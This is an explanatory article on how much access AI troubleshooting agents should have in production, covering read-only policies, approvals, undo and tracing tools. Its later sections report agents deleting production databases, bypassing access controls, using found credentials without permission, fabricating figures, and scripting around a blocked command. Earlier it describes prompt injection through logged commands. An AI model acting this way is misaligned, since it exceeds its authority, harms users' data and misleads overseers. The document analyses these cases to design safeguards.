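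A policy that also stops the agent from making repairs adds a wait for an engineer. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas mention that Google's reliability engineers typically aim to acknowledge an alert within 5 minutes. Suppose an engineer joins the checkout incident after 5 minutes, and each repair takes 10. The agent will have finished its two probes by then, so the incident lasts 5 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 13.3 = 16 minutes on average. If the agent could make repairs itself, the average would be 12.6 minutes. Without any agent, the engineer would have to run the same probes after joining, and the average would be 17.6 minutes.

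### How far reading alone can go

The main argument for a read-only policy is that production systems already record most of the evidence an investigator needs. Google's AI Alert, which is read-only, has about two minutes to search monitoring data, logs, change records and maps of service dependencies before it adds its findings to an alert. A related system then uses the evidence to suggest a likely cause and ways to check it, but leaves any action to the engineer. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that in an A/B test at Google, this information alone reduced the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%.

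Somarouthu gives an example from Kiro in which read-only access was enough to overturn the obvious explanation. Errors from a new AI model looked like a general shortage of capacity. The agent matched each error to its request's routing record and found that 96.5% of them came from two of the isolated groups of servers. Still using read-only credentials, it checked why those groups were different and found a bug in another service. An engineer could have done the same analysis, but only by combining records from dozens of accounts during an incident.

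Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls are reads. This is a company's account of its own system, with no comparison group. An agent with mostly read-only access will make mostly read-only calls, so the figure doesn't measure how often a forbidden test would have helped. The agent could also be running active tests often, since 31 reads and one active test in every investigation would give the same percentage.

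The other main argument for a read-only policy is that it limits the damage from a mistake. In SREGym, agents often settled on the wrong cause, and one of them then attempted more repairs. An agent without write access can still mislead the engineer who reads its report, but the engineer has a chance to notice the error before anyone changes the service. For this reason, Du and colleagues call read-only diagnosis a useful boundary in its own right. They recommend recording the diagnosis, the proposed change, the authorized action and the confirmed recovery separately, so that a plausible diagnosis isn't treated as permission to act.

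### What a read-only agent can still get wrong

Reads can overload or block a service, as the earlier database scans and cluster listings show. Google therefore sets rate limits specifically for agents and uses automated circuit breakers, which cut off an agent that gets stuck in a loop or uses too many resources. These limits should apply to reads as well as writes.

Reading also exposes the agent to text that an attacker may have written. In *AI Agents for Incident Response*, Budichenko describes an attack in which someone gets an application to log a malicious command. An agent that later reads the log while investigating an incident follows the command and leaks passwords or customer data. On the checkout service, an attacker could type such a command into the name field of a payment form, then trigger an error that makes the service log it.

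The Model Context Protocol post explains the danger using what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent is at risk of leaking data if it can read private data, sees content from untrusted sources and can send messages to the outside. A troubleshooting agent often meets all three conditions even when it cannot change production. It may find passwords in a configuration file, read text written by customers in a log and post its findings to an outside service.

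A company can reduce this risk by removing passwords and card numbers from the logs before they reach the model, and by letting the agent send its findings only to an internal ticket. The post also suggests tightening approvals after an agent has read untrusted content. But a troubleshooting agent usually reads logs within its first few steps, so the tighter rules would apply to almost the whole investigation.

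Some faults also leave no recorded evidence until someone runs a test. In an example from Du and colleagues, the beam in Argonne's particle accelerator was moving 60 times per second. The currents in the magnets' power supplies change too fast for the facility to record them continuously. An agent set up and triggered a recording, then found one power supply with much more 60-hertz variation than the others. The facility has scheduled that power supply for inspection. A policy that allowed only existing data would have ruled out this recording. In production, such a policy could also rule out turning on detailed logging for a few minutes.

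### Adding human approval for active tests

A graded policy can allow such tests without letting the agent act freely. The Azure SRE Agent has three run modes. In ReadOnly mode it only monitors. In Review mode it runs reads immediately and asks for approval before each write, and in Autonomous mode it makes changes without asking, within its permissions. Approval in Review mode depends on whether a command writes, so a database query that puts a heavy load on the system can run without approval, while a harmless label change needs it.

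Waiting for approval can do more harm than the approval prevents. Suppose the checkout agent wants to restart an instance during a full outage, and an engineer takes 5 minutes to respond. The restart's expected harm is only 2 minutes of full outage, so the wait adds more downtime than the engineer could prevent, even by stopping every dangerous restart. If only one payment in ten is failing, the same wait is equivalent to 0.5 minutes of full outage, and approval is worthwhile if the engineer prevents at least a quarter of the expected harm.

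The agent can do better by asking for approval only when the risk is high. In the earlier example, the restart is risky only in the one incident in five when the service is close to saturation. If the agent checks utilization first and asks only in those incidents, approval adds an average of 0.2 × 5 = 1 minute and can prevent up to 2 minutes of outage. The agent could also ask for approval at the start of the investigation and run its read-only probes while it waits.

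Google's system adjusts approval in a similar way. An agent can change production only by sending a request to a separate control program. The program does a dry run to predict the action's effects without carrying it out. It also checks that the action relates to an open incident and looks for other actions in progress. If the risk appears high or the production system is behaving unusually, a request that would normally run automatically goes to an engineer instead. Engineers can also pause all agents' actions at once.

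Human approval is a weak safeguard if people approve requests without reading them. Budichenko argues that engineers tend to "rubber-stamp" an AI's suggestions, but cites no study in the slides to support this. Asking less often should help, and so should giving the engineer something specific to judge. For the checkout restart, the request could include the instance name, the current utilization, the estimated risk, and what each result would mean.

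This information would help in an example from Microsoft's documentation. A service's memory use has risen for about two hours and reached 94%. The agent finds no recent releases, recalls that a restart fixed a similar problem before, and proposes another. An engineer approves it, memory use falls to 42%, and the agent reports the incident as resolved. The restart is a reasonable repair, but a leaking process would also look healthy just after a restart, and needing a second one makes a leak more likely. If the agent had mentioned this in its request, the engineer could have asked for a heap dump first and kept the incident open to watch for a relapse.

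An approval can also become out of date if traffic rises or another instance fails while the agent waits. Du and colleagues recommend tying each approval to a specific target and change, with conditions that the system checks again just before acting. For example, an engineer might approve the checkout restart only while utilization stays below 60%. If utilization has reached 90% by the time the agent is ready, the agent has to ask again.

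## Running a risky probe on a copy, on a small share of traffic, or with an undo

Human approval determines whether a risky diagnostic probe runs, but an agent can sometimes investigate the same question more safely, for example by testing a copy of the system, limiting the test to a few customers, or making the change reversible. Each method prevents some kinds of harm but not others, and most provide less information than the original probe.

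### Testing a copy

A replica is a second database that continuously receives the first one's changes, and a snapshot is a copy frozen at one moment. If an agent runs a slow search on a replica, the search doesn't compete with customers' payments for the disk. On a snapshot restored to a separate machine, the agent can run EXPLAIN ANALYZE on a deletion without losing live data. But the copy contains the same card numbers as the original, and a copied checkout service still connected to the real payment provider can charge real cards.

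Some questions have no answer on a copy. For example, a replica's lock table doesn't list the payments waiting for locks on the main database. Other questions have an answer only some of the time. Suppose the agent copies a failing checkout instance and restarts the copy. If the copy shows the fault with probability r, regardless of the cause, and the agent can tell when it does, then

gain on the copy = r × gain on the live system

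At r = 0.8, the information gained from restarting a copy falls from 1.157 bits to 0.925, which is less than the 0.971 bits from reading the configuration history. Restarting a copy yields more information than reading the history only if r is above 0.84.

The information lost by using a copy can matter more than the risk avoided. With 10-minute repairs, the live restart saves 7 minutes of repair time but causes an expected 2 minutes of outage, for a net saving of 5 minutes. The copy causes no outage and saves 5.6 minutes, so it is better only if the agent can build it in less than 0.6 minutes. With 60-minute repairs, the live restart saves 42 minutes, or 40 after subtracting the outage, and the copy saves 33.6. The live restart is then better by 6.4 minutes even if building the copy takes no time.

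### Causes that a copy leaves behind

The formula assumes that the copy is equally likely to show the fault under every cause. That isn't true for the faulty node, because a copy on another machine doesn't have the defective hardware. Suppose the copy shows the other three faults 80% of the time and never shows the node fault. If the copy works normally, the probability of a faulty node should rise from 0.1 to 0.36. An agent that used a single r for all causes would leave it at 0.1.

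Under these assumptions, the agent gains 0.756 bits from the test instead of 0.925, because a healthy copy could mean either that the node was faulty or that the copy failed to reproduce the problem. A healthy copy even slightly raises the agent's uncertainty, from 1.85 bits to 1.92.

A newly started copy without customer traffic shows even less. It has no competing payments to hold locks, its memory is empty, and it runs on different hardware, so it can show only one of the four causes, the bad configuration change. At best, it provides the same 0.971 bits as the configuration history, which the agent can read in a minute.

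SREGym, the live-cluster benchmark, includes a failure that depends on traffic in this way. Clark and colleagues gave a hotel booking application a 50-millisecond connection timeout and up to 30 retries, then sent it 3,000 requests per second. A brief CPU shortage started a storm of retries that continued after the shortage ended. A copy with the same settings but little traffic would probably look healthy.

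Matching version numbers don't guarantee a faithful copy either. Chen and colleagues saw three tools change their responses after a reinstall of the same version.

Self-contained tasks are easier to copy. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) recreated agents' work on command-line tasks by replaying the agents' commands in new environments, and 98% of 2,549 replays gave a usable result. A usable result doesn't prove that the copy matched exactly, and these tasks had no live customers or failing hardware to reproduce.

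### Testing one instance with real traffic

The checkout restart already affects only one instance directly. The main danger is that the other nine must take on its load. The agent can avoid this by leaving all ten running, starting an eleventh on another node, and sending it a share of the payments.

This test has the same three possible outcomes as the restart, so it still provides 1.157 bits of information. It also preserves the memory of the failing process for a later heap dump. The main remaining risk is that the new instance opens more connections to a database that may already be struggling.

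Reducing the share of traffic protects more customers but can slow the test. If the process leaks memory on each request, a leak that shows up in 15 minutes under normal traffic takes 150 minutes to show up on an instance with a tenth of that traffic.

A test on one instance can also mislead when all the instances cause the problem together. Suppose the database is overloaded and a new setting would halve the number of queries from each checkout instance. Changing one of ten instances would reduce the total by only 5%, which may be too little to shorten the queue. The agent might then reject a setting that would have solved the problem if applied to every instance.

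### Sampling and time limits

Sampling reduces a probe's load by recording only some events, but the agent may have to wait longer to catch a rare one. Suppose checkout receives 1,000 requests per second and one in every 1,000 triggers an error. Recording every request for a minute would capture about 60 errors. Recording a random 1% for the same minute has only a 45% chance of capturing at least one. After five minutes, the chance rises to 95%.

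A time limit caps how long a probe can block other work. The database server should enforce it, because a query can keep running after the agent stops waiting for the answer. Temporary changes need a limit too. For example, detailed logging should turn itself off after a few minutes even if the agent has crashed.

A query that times out returns no data, but the timeout can still be evidence, and an agent that treats it as a failed probe loses that information. Suppose a query on the payments table times out 50% of the time when lock contention is the cause and 10% of the time otherwise. If the agent initially puts the probability of contention at 30%, a timeout raises it to 68%.

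### Dry runs and other previews

Kubernetes offers dry runs for many changes. Its API server checks the request and returns the result without saving anything, so the agent can catch an invalid setting or a missing permission. But a dry run doesn't show how the service would respond, so a dry run of the checkout restart gives no information about the cause, although it may reveal an error in the command.

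Trofimov and Novikov describe two other kinds of preview for actions that affect outside systems. A quote gives the terms of an action, such as its price, without carrying it out. A hold is a provisional reservation that expires unless someone confirms it. The checkout agent could test the connection to the payment provider by placing a small hold on a company card and letting it expire. This tests more of the payment process than a dry run would, but not the final transfer of money.

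### Tracing tools built for live systems

Some tools make it safer to observe the live system directly. DTrace, which Sun Microsystems built for its Solaris operating system, is an early example. Its most basic principle, according to Cantrill (2005), in *DTrace Safety*, is that it must not be able to cause a system failure by accident. Cantrill, Shapiro and Leventhal (2004), in *Dynamic Instrumentation of Production Systems*, describe how the design enforces this in the kernel, the core of the operating system:

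- DTrace inserts its measuring code only while someone is using it, so it doesn't slow the system at other times.
- Its scripts can only jump forward, which rules out loops and therefore endless ones.
- Ordinary scripts cannot write to the kernel's memory. The few actions that do change the system, such as stopping a process, need extra privileges, and an administrator can disable them.
- If a script tries to read an invalid address, DTrace abandons that step and reports an error. It also blocks reads from device memory, because reading some devices changes their state.
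- When its storage is full, DTrace discards new records and counts them, so the investigator knows that data is missing.

The investigator gives up loops and sometimes loses records. The design also doesn't prevent slowdowns, as Piotrowski's 386% slowdown from overly broad tracing showed.

Probing the production system lets the investigator study faults that a copy wouldn't have. Sun used DTrace on a sluggish production server with about 170 users. The investigators first identified the programs that were making processors interrupt one another, then the system call responsible, and finally the applications behind it. They traced much of the load to six copies of a stock ticker, each of which created and destroyed a graphics object 100 times per second. Stopping them reduced the interruptions by 64%. A copy of the server without its users' desktop programs would not have had this problem.

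Linux has a similar facility called eBPF, which tracing tools such as bpftrace use to load small programs into the kernel. Linux checks the whole program before accepting it, whereas DTrace catches some errors as a script runs. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page, the verifier first checks the program's structure for problems such as loops and instructions that can never run. It then simulates the possible paths and tracks which values each one could produce. For example, it rejects a program that reads the first 14 bytes of a network packet without first checking that the packet is long enough.

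*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) explains that a program's type also limits which kernel functions it can call. The eBPF verifier checks a program before any of it runs, so an agent learns early if the program is unacceptable, but the verifier may also reject a harmless program that it cannot prove safe.

An eBPF program that passes these checks can still change the system. Some eBPF programs can change network packets, and Clark and colleagues used eBPF in SREGym to make system calls fail on purpose. A company can reduce this risk by giving the agent a few prewritten tracing scripts, with limits on how many events they record, instead of permission to load its own programs.

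### How Stratus reverses a failed change

An undo lets an agent make a change in production and reverse it if it does harm. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built this into Stratus, one of the agents that Clark and colleagues later tested in SREGym. Its safety rule, transactional no-regression, requires that each group of commands leave the system no worse than before. Stratus measures how bad things are with a severity score, a weighted count of active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. It handles each group of up to 20 commands in four steps:

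1. It records the current state and severity.
2. It runs the commands.
3. It measures the severity again.
4. It keeps the changes if the system is still running and the severity is no higher. Otherwise, it reverses them.

Stratus undoes its changes by saving the earlier state of each object it changes, then restoring those states in reverse order. Kubernetes makes this practical because it continually adjusts the system to match a declared state. In one of the paper's examples, an attempt to install a bad software version raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo returns it to 15. Stratus rejects actions it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

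The guarantee depends on several assumptions that may not hold in production. Only one agent may change the system at a time, but during an incident an engineer might change the same setting, and an undo could then erase the engineer's work. Read-only commands must not affect the severity, although a heavy query can. The undo must also restore the earlier state exactly, which Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge is difficult for applications' own data and for outside systems. For example, after a restart, Stratus can restore an instance's settings but not the old process's memory.

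Users also experience whatever happens before the undo. In another of the paper's examples, a successful repair raises the severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9. An undo can shorten the harm. If it ended the checkout restart's possible 40-minute outage after 5 minutes, the expected outage would fall from 2 minutes to 0.25 minutes. But if customers' retries were keeping the service overloaded, reversing the restart might not end the outage.

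The rule suits repairs better than active tests, because it keeps any change that leaves the severity the same. If an agent changes a setting to test a suspicion and the severity doesn't change, the rule leaves the new setting in place. After a test, the agent should restore the original setting whether or not the severity has risen.

Chen, Pan and colleagues measured how much undo helps by removing parts of Stratus and running it with GPT-4o on two benchmarks of simulated cloud failures.

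| Version of Stratus | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after undoing a failed repair | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retries without undoing it | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| Makes only one attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |

On AIOpsLab, Stratus solved only one more problem by retrying without an undo than with a single attempt, while adding the undo solved six more. On ITBench, the undo did not change the success rate. In eight of the ITBench problems, restarting the affected containers cleared the simulated fault, so Stratus could succeed without riskier changes. The results suggest that an undo helps most when failed repairs leave damage behind, but the numbers of problems are small.

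Evidence from production is scarcer. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of cloud reliability research, reports that support for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, finds that researchers often propose rollback mechanisms but almost never measure how well agents recover. *UndoBench* (2026) begins to fill this gap by measuring recovery, using 36 workflows and 36 faults that interrupt them, separately from the ability to do the task without faults.

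### What an undo cannot reach

Undo works least well when an action affects something outside the system the agent controls. Trofimov and Novikov list eight ways such effects can go wrong. The table applies them to the checkout service.

| Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | A test payment times out, the agent sends it again, and both charges go through |
| Missing effect | The agent assumes that a refund succeeded after a timeout and closes the task, but the customer never receives it |
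| Orphaned compensation | The agent refunds a test payment without knowing whether the charge went through, and it had not |
| Residue | The agent cancels a test payment, but the provider keeps its fee |
| Premature effect | The agent tells customers that payments work again before it finishes testing, and the test then fails |
| Contaminated work | A second agent sends customers to a test instance that the first agent then removes |
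| Conflicting effects | Two agents change the same setting without seeing each other's change |
| Phantom compensation | The agent cancels a test order after the warehouse has shipped it |

The first three anomalies arise because a timeout doesn't show whether an action took effect. Undoing the action is then as risky as repeating it. The agent needs a way to look up the outcome, or a payment reference that lets the provider recognize a repeated request. Restoring the agent's own saved state can cause the same problem. *Always-On Agents* describes attacks in which a restored agent repeats an action it has already taken or regains a permission that should have expired.

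The last anomaly has no general remedy once it has happened. Cancelling the order changes the shop's records, but the parcel is already on its way. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the only dependable protection is to control who can see an effect before it is final. For example, a test order could carry a mark that keeps it out of the warehouse's queue. None of the six agent systems they reviewed controlled outsiders' reactions.

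### When an agent's checks damage its own work

An agent also needs to probe the system after a repair to see whether it worked, and a careless probe can break what the agent just fixed. Luo and colleagues studied how ten agents checked their work on 89 command-line tasks. The agents almost always checked a finished solution but detected only 61% of the incorrect ones. When the checks found no error, the solution was correct only 52% of the time.

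To improve this, the researchers let a smaller model complete a solution and then had a stronger model check and repair it. They instructed the stronger model to run any check that could change or destroy something on a copy, or with temporary files, databases or services. It also had to clean up afterward, set time limits on commands that might block, and inspect the real result again after any check that could have changed it. The researchers then trained the smaller model on the stronger model's successful checks and repairs, leaving out the instructions.

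| Model | Success rate before training | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 49.8% |

These gains of 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points come from the whole training method, and Luo and colleagues didn't test the rule about copies separately. They also didn't measure how often checks damaged a solution. A correct solution became incorrect by the end, for any reason, in fewer than 2% of the trained models' runs, so checks can't have caused lasting damage more often than that.

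According to the instructions, testing with a temporary stand-in cannot prove that the finished system works with its real dependencies. After correcting the checkout configuration, an agent could test a payment on a copy with a simulated payment provider, but it would still need to watch the error rate of real payments before closing the incident.

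## Reported failures of agents in production, and what a read-only policy would have stopped

Since July 2025, companies, users and journalists have reported AI agents that deleted production data, interrupted a service or entered systems without permission. Few of these agents were investigating an outage, but each had to decide how much to check before it acted. The cases give some evidence on whether diagnostic probes or poorly informed changes do more harm, and on what a read-only policy would have prevented.

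### Deletions that followed too little checking

The best-documented case is the loss of the database behind DataTalks.Club, a site that offers free data engineering courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, gives an hour-by-hour account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. In February 2026, he was using Claude Code to set up a second website on AWS. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and records the ones it manages in a state file. That file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform treated the existing resources as missing and began creating duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

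The agent used AWS's command-line tool to identify duplicate resources and began deleting them. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied an archive containing the old state file to the new computer, and the agent unpacked it over the current one. The agent then proposed "terraform destroy", a command that deletes every resource listed in the state file. Grigorev let it go ahead because he believed the file listed only duplicates. The file now listed the whole course platform, so the command deleted the servers, the network and a database with two and a half years of students' work.

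The agent had probed for duplicates, but the resulting list didn't show what the new command would delete. Terraform can list the contents of a state file or preview a deletion without carrying it out, and either would have shown the production database. Recovery took about 24 hours, so a 10-second check is worth running if it has more than a 1 in 8,640 chance of preventing an outage that long.

A check helps only if someone has time to act on the result. Earlier that evening, Terraform's plan had shown about a hundred new resources when Grigorev expected five or six. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he explains that he had turned off the agent's requests for approval, so it was already carrying out the plan while he was still taking in the number.

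A similar mistake took down PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental businesses, on April 24, 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a testing environment, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It sent the request with an access token it had found in an unrelated file, and this deleted the production database. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings.

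Of all the deletions, this one most resembles troubleshooting, because the agent was trying to fix a fault. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. This is plausible, but the agent wrote it after the event, so it isn't a reliable record of what led to the command. Querying which environments used the volume would have exposed the error. The agent could also have read Railway's documentation, which warned that the request would permanently delete the volume and all its data. A Railway employee quotes the documentation in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about an earlier deletion.

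OpenAI's system card for its GPT-5.6 models, a report on their safety tests, describes another case in which an agent deleted the wrong target. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, a user approved deleting three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped their active processes and deleted workspaces that may have contained unsaved work. The failed search should have made the agent doubt that it was looking in the right place. According to the card, as quoted in Hyrax (2026), the model tends to assume an action is allowed unless the user has clearly prohibited it.

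Prisma, a database software company, cites a case in which an agent asked to add one field dropped 87 tables. The settings file pointed to the production database, which the agent could have discovered by reading the address.

In these cases, the agents were mistaken about the target of a command. The entropy calculations in earlier sections measure uncertainty about the cause of a fault, but an agent can be certain of the cause and still delete the wrong database. It therefore needs a second kind of probe before a destructive command, to establish what the command will affect.

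### Two deletions with unclear or disputed causes

The reason for the Replit deletion of July 2025 is less clear. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog. Lemkin then told the agent to freeze the code. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that the agent deleted the live database during the freeze.

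According to Tom's Hardware, the agent "panicked", which doesn't identify any mistaken belief that led to the deletion. Afterward, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. Replit recovered the data. Reading the documentation would not have prevented the deletion, but it could have kept Lemkin from believing the data was gone.

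Whether an agent was to blame for the AWS outage of December 2025 is disputed. According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". This interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes one of the newspaper's sources as saying the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. Kiro is separate from the agent described earlier, which investigates alarms for the Kiro service.

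Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave the wrong access, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. The Financial Times also reported a second outage, which The Decoder says involved another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called that claim "entirely false".

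The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. A misconfigured role can make a deletion possible, but a person or an agent still has to choose it. Amazon doesn't deny in its reply that Kiro chose to delete the environment, and neither account gives enough detail to show what Kiro believed or which check would have changed its decision. Under either explanation, a role without write access would have blocked the deletion. But a read-only policy depends on someone configuring the role correctly, and Amazon attributes the outage to a misconfigured role. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

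### Cases in which reading was the harm

In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing cases in which its models had acted against instructions or without authorization. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 by mid-October. Some did not involve investigation, such as one in which a model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found, but at least three began with a search for information.

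In the first incident, a government website refused the first request from an internal model working on a research task. The model got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. Another read would not have corrected the model, because the refusal had already shown that it lacked permission. An automated grader then marked some of the model's answers as correct, which could encourage similar behavior if the model were trained on those grades.

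In the second case, a model was trying to answer a routine question about earnings in a California county. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the model used exposed credentials without authorization, still failed to find the figures, and made them up. In the third case, a model looking up public data got into an organization's internal systems and changed them. OpenAI rated this case and the hospital case critical.

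The GPT-5.6 system card describes a clear case of troubleshooting. A user had asked the model to keep a data pipeline running, and one of the pipeline's jobs could not read its cloud files. The model searched a hidden cache for credentials and, as Hyrax notes, used them without the user's authorization. It copied them to another machine and restarted the job there. Reading the cache changed nothing, but it gave the model access the user had not approved.

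A troubleshooting agent will often meet refusals like these, because expired passwords and missing permissions are common causes of service failures. The refusal is a useful probe result because it suggests a possible cause. An agent that bypasses it may lose that evidence as well as exceed its authority.

### Comparing the nine cases

The table leaves out the Prisma case, for which there is less detail, and the second AWS outage, which Amazon denies. "Read-only credentials" means the agent's own account could not write to production.

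| Case | Task | Harmful act | Mistaken belief | Read that would have corrected it | Would read-only credentials have blocked it? | Could the agent still have done the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Build an app, then change nothing | Unrequested deletion | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes, during the freeze |
| AWS and Kiro | Resolve an issue | Repair | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, if configured correctly | Diagnosis only |
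| DataTalks.Club | Delete duplicate resources | Cleanup | The state file lists only duplicates | List the state file | Yes | No, but it could have written a plan |
| PocketOS | Routine task in staging | Repair | The volume affects only staging | Look up where the volume is in use | No, it found another token | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6, virtual machines | Delete three machines | Cleanup | Other machines are acceptable substitutes | Check the machines' names and active work | Yes | No |
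| GPT-5.6, cached credentials | Keep a pipeline running | Repair | It may use credentials it finds | None, it needed to ask | No | Diagnosis only |
| OpenAI, hospital data | Research | Probe | Unclear | None, the site had refused | No | Only if the data was available with permission |
| OpenAI, county earnings | Answer a question | Probe, then invented figures | Unclear | None, it needed authorization | No | It could have reported finding no answer |
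| OpenAI, internal systems | Look up public data | Probe that led to changes | Unknown | Unknown | Probably not | Probably, from public sources |

In three cases, all from OpenAI's disclosures, the agent's investigation itself caused the harm. In the DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and virtual machine cases, the agent checked too little before making a harmful change. In the cached-credentials case, the agent needed permission more than information. There is too little evidence to classify the Replit and Kiro cases.

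The count is therefore a tie, but the two groups involve different kinds of harm. All three harmful investigations involved unauthorized access. None of the five cases in which an agent deleted data or resources is known to have resulted from a diagnostic probe, and in at least three the agent checked too little before acting. In none of the nine cases did a heavy query or a heap dump slow the service under investigation, which was the danger described earlier.

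Read-only credentials would have blocked four of the nine cases. In the other five, the agent used access that nobody had given it, so limits on its own account would probably have made no difference. A read-only policy therefore has to cover any credentials the agent can find. Filters on individual commands are no substitute. Grigorev mentions a post about an agent that was blocked from running a delete command and wrote a script to do the same thing.

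In three of the four cases where a read-only policy would have blocked the failure, it would also have kept the agent from finishing the task by itself. Narrower write access would have been better in two of them. The agent removing virtual machines needed permission to delete only the three that the user had named. Grigorev's agent needed access only to the new website, and it had advised him to keep the two sites in separate Terraform projects. He declined because combining them would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

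At PocketOS, the token was meant for managing domain names, but it could also delete production data. Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict its tokens. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, says narrower tokens existed but the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway has since changed its API so that deletions take effect only after 48 hours, as they already did on its website.

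All three companies that lost a database got their data back, largely because the provider had kept a copy or offered a rollback. AWS had deleted DataTalks.Club's automatic backups along with the database, but it found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see. The deletion on Railway also made PocketOS's backups look unavailable, and Crane first had to restore a three-month-old copy. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage and tests every night that he can restore one. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, so they write a plan and he carries it out.

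### What the published cases leave out

Few researchers have collected such incidents systematically. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by a group that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. The cases come from three sources:

- METR's own tests of models' abilities supplied 18. The group chose these as the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating.
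- Public documents supplied 24, which METR found with the help of a language-model agent. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post.
- Companies that took part in a METR assessment supplied 2 anonymously.

METR grades each case on deception and on overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. A language model then ranks the cases within each level. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

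These figures don't measure how often agents cause accidents in production. The catalogue covers only deliberate overreach, so it would leave out honest mistakes such as Grigorev's approved deletion or a query that unexpectedly blocked a database. The high number of Anthropic cases may reflect how much Anthropic publishes. METR warns that companies may have missed much more severe incidents or chosen not to report them.

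The published cases show that destructive failures are possible but not how likely they are, because nobody has a count of the agent sessions in which nothing went wrong. Five destructive cases in 10,000 sessions would be an alarming rate of 1 in 2,000, while five in 100 million would be 1 in 20 million.

Dramatic cases are also much more likely to become public. A founder who writes about an agent's "confession" is likely to find more readers than one who describes an afternoon of slow service. The customer in the Railway support thread lost a database volume on April 13, 2026, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own. It is unclear from the thread whether an agent was involved. That case attracted little attention, but PocketOS has an entry in the public AI Incident Database, which relies largely on press coverage.

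This bias affects the comparison between probes and repairs. Suppose agents caused 6 deletions and 100 brief slowdowns, and half of the deletions but only 1% of the slowdowns became public. On average, people would hear about 3 deletions and 1 slowdown, and they would have a 37% chance of hearing about no slowdowns. The table contains no harmful queries, but this is therefore weak evidence that such queries are rare.

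Slowdowns are also hard to trace to an agent. If an agent uses an engineer's credentials, the database log records the engineer's account. The slowdown usually ends with the query, and if it happens during an incident, responders can mistake it for part of the original fault. Investigators traced the OpenAI outage of December 2024, which took down a whole service, to a monitoring tool, but a query that delays payments for a minute rarely gets that much attention. Giving each agent its own account would make these cases easier to find.

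Developers also control much of what the public learns. OpenAI's disclosure framework is voluntary, and Forlini notes that researchers and journalists reported some incidents before the company did. Even the developer may not know what its agents have done. All four cases that OpenAI added in October happened in June, and it learned of three of them only in August or September.

Secondary reports can misstate the cause or outcome of a failure. GetSetLive's *When AI Failed to Debug a Production Outage* says Claude Code destroyed the DataTalks.Club platform because the state file was missing, and never asked for approval. According to Grigorev, the damage happened because the production state file was by then in place, and he had approved the command. With an empty state file, the command would have had nothing to delete. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and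 Fakes Data* (2025), an incident monitor entry with an AI-written summary, refers to permanent data loss, although Replit recovered the data.

### Agents as first responders

Companies are deciding how much access to give agents without knowing how often agents fail. The software engineer Boris Tane argues in *On-Call is Now Theatre* that agents can already do most of the work of on-call engineers, who must respond when an alert goes off. He proposes that an agent investigate every alert and fix what it can. It would wake an engineer only for a new kind of problem, and would hand over the evidence it had collected. Tane doubts that most teams will do this, but he has started a company based on the idea.

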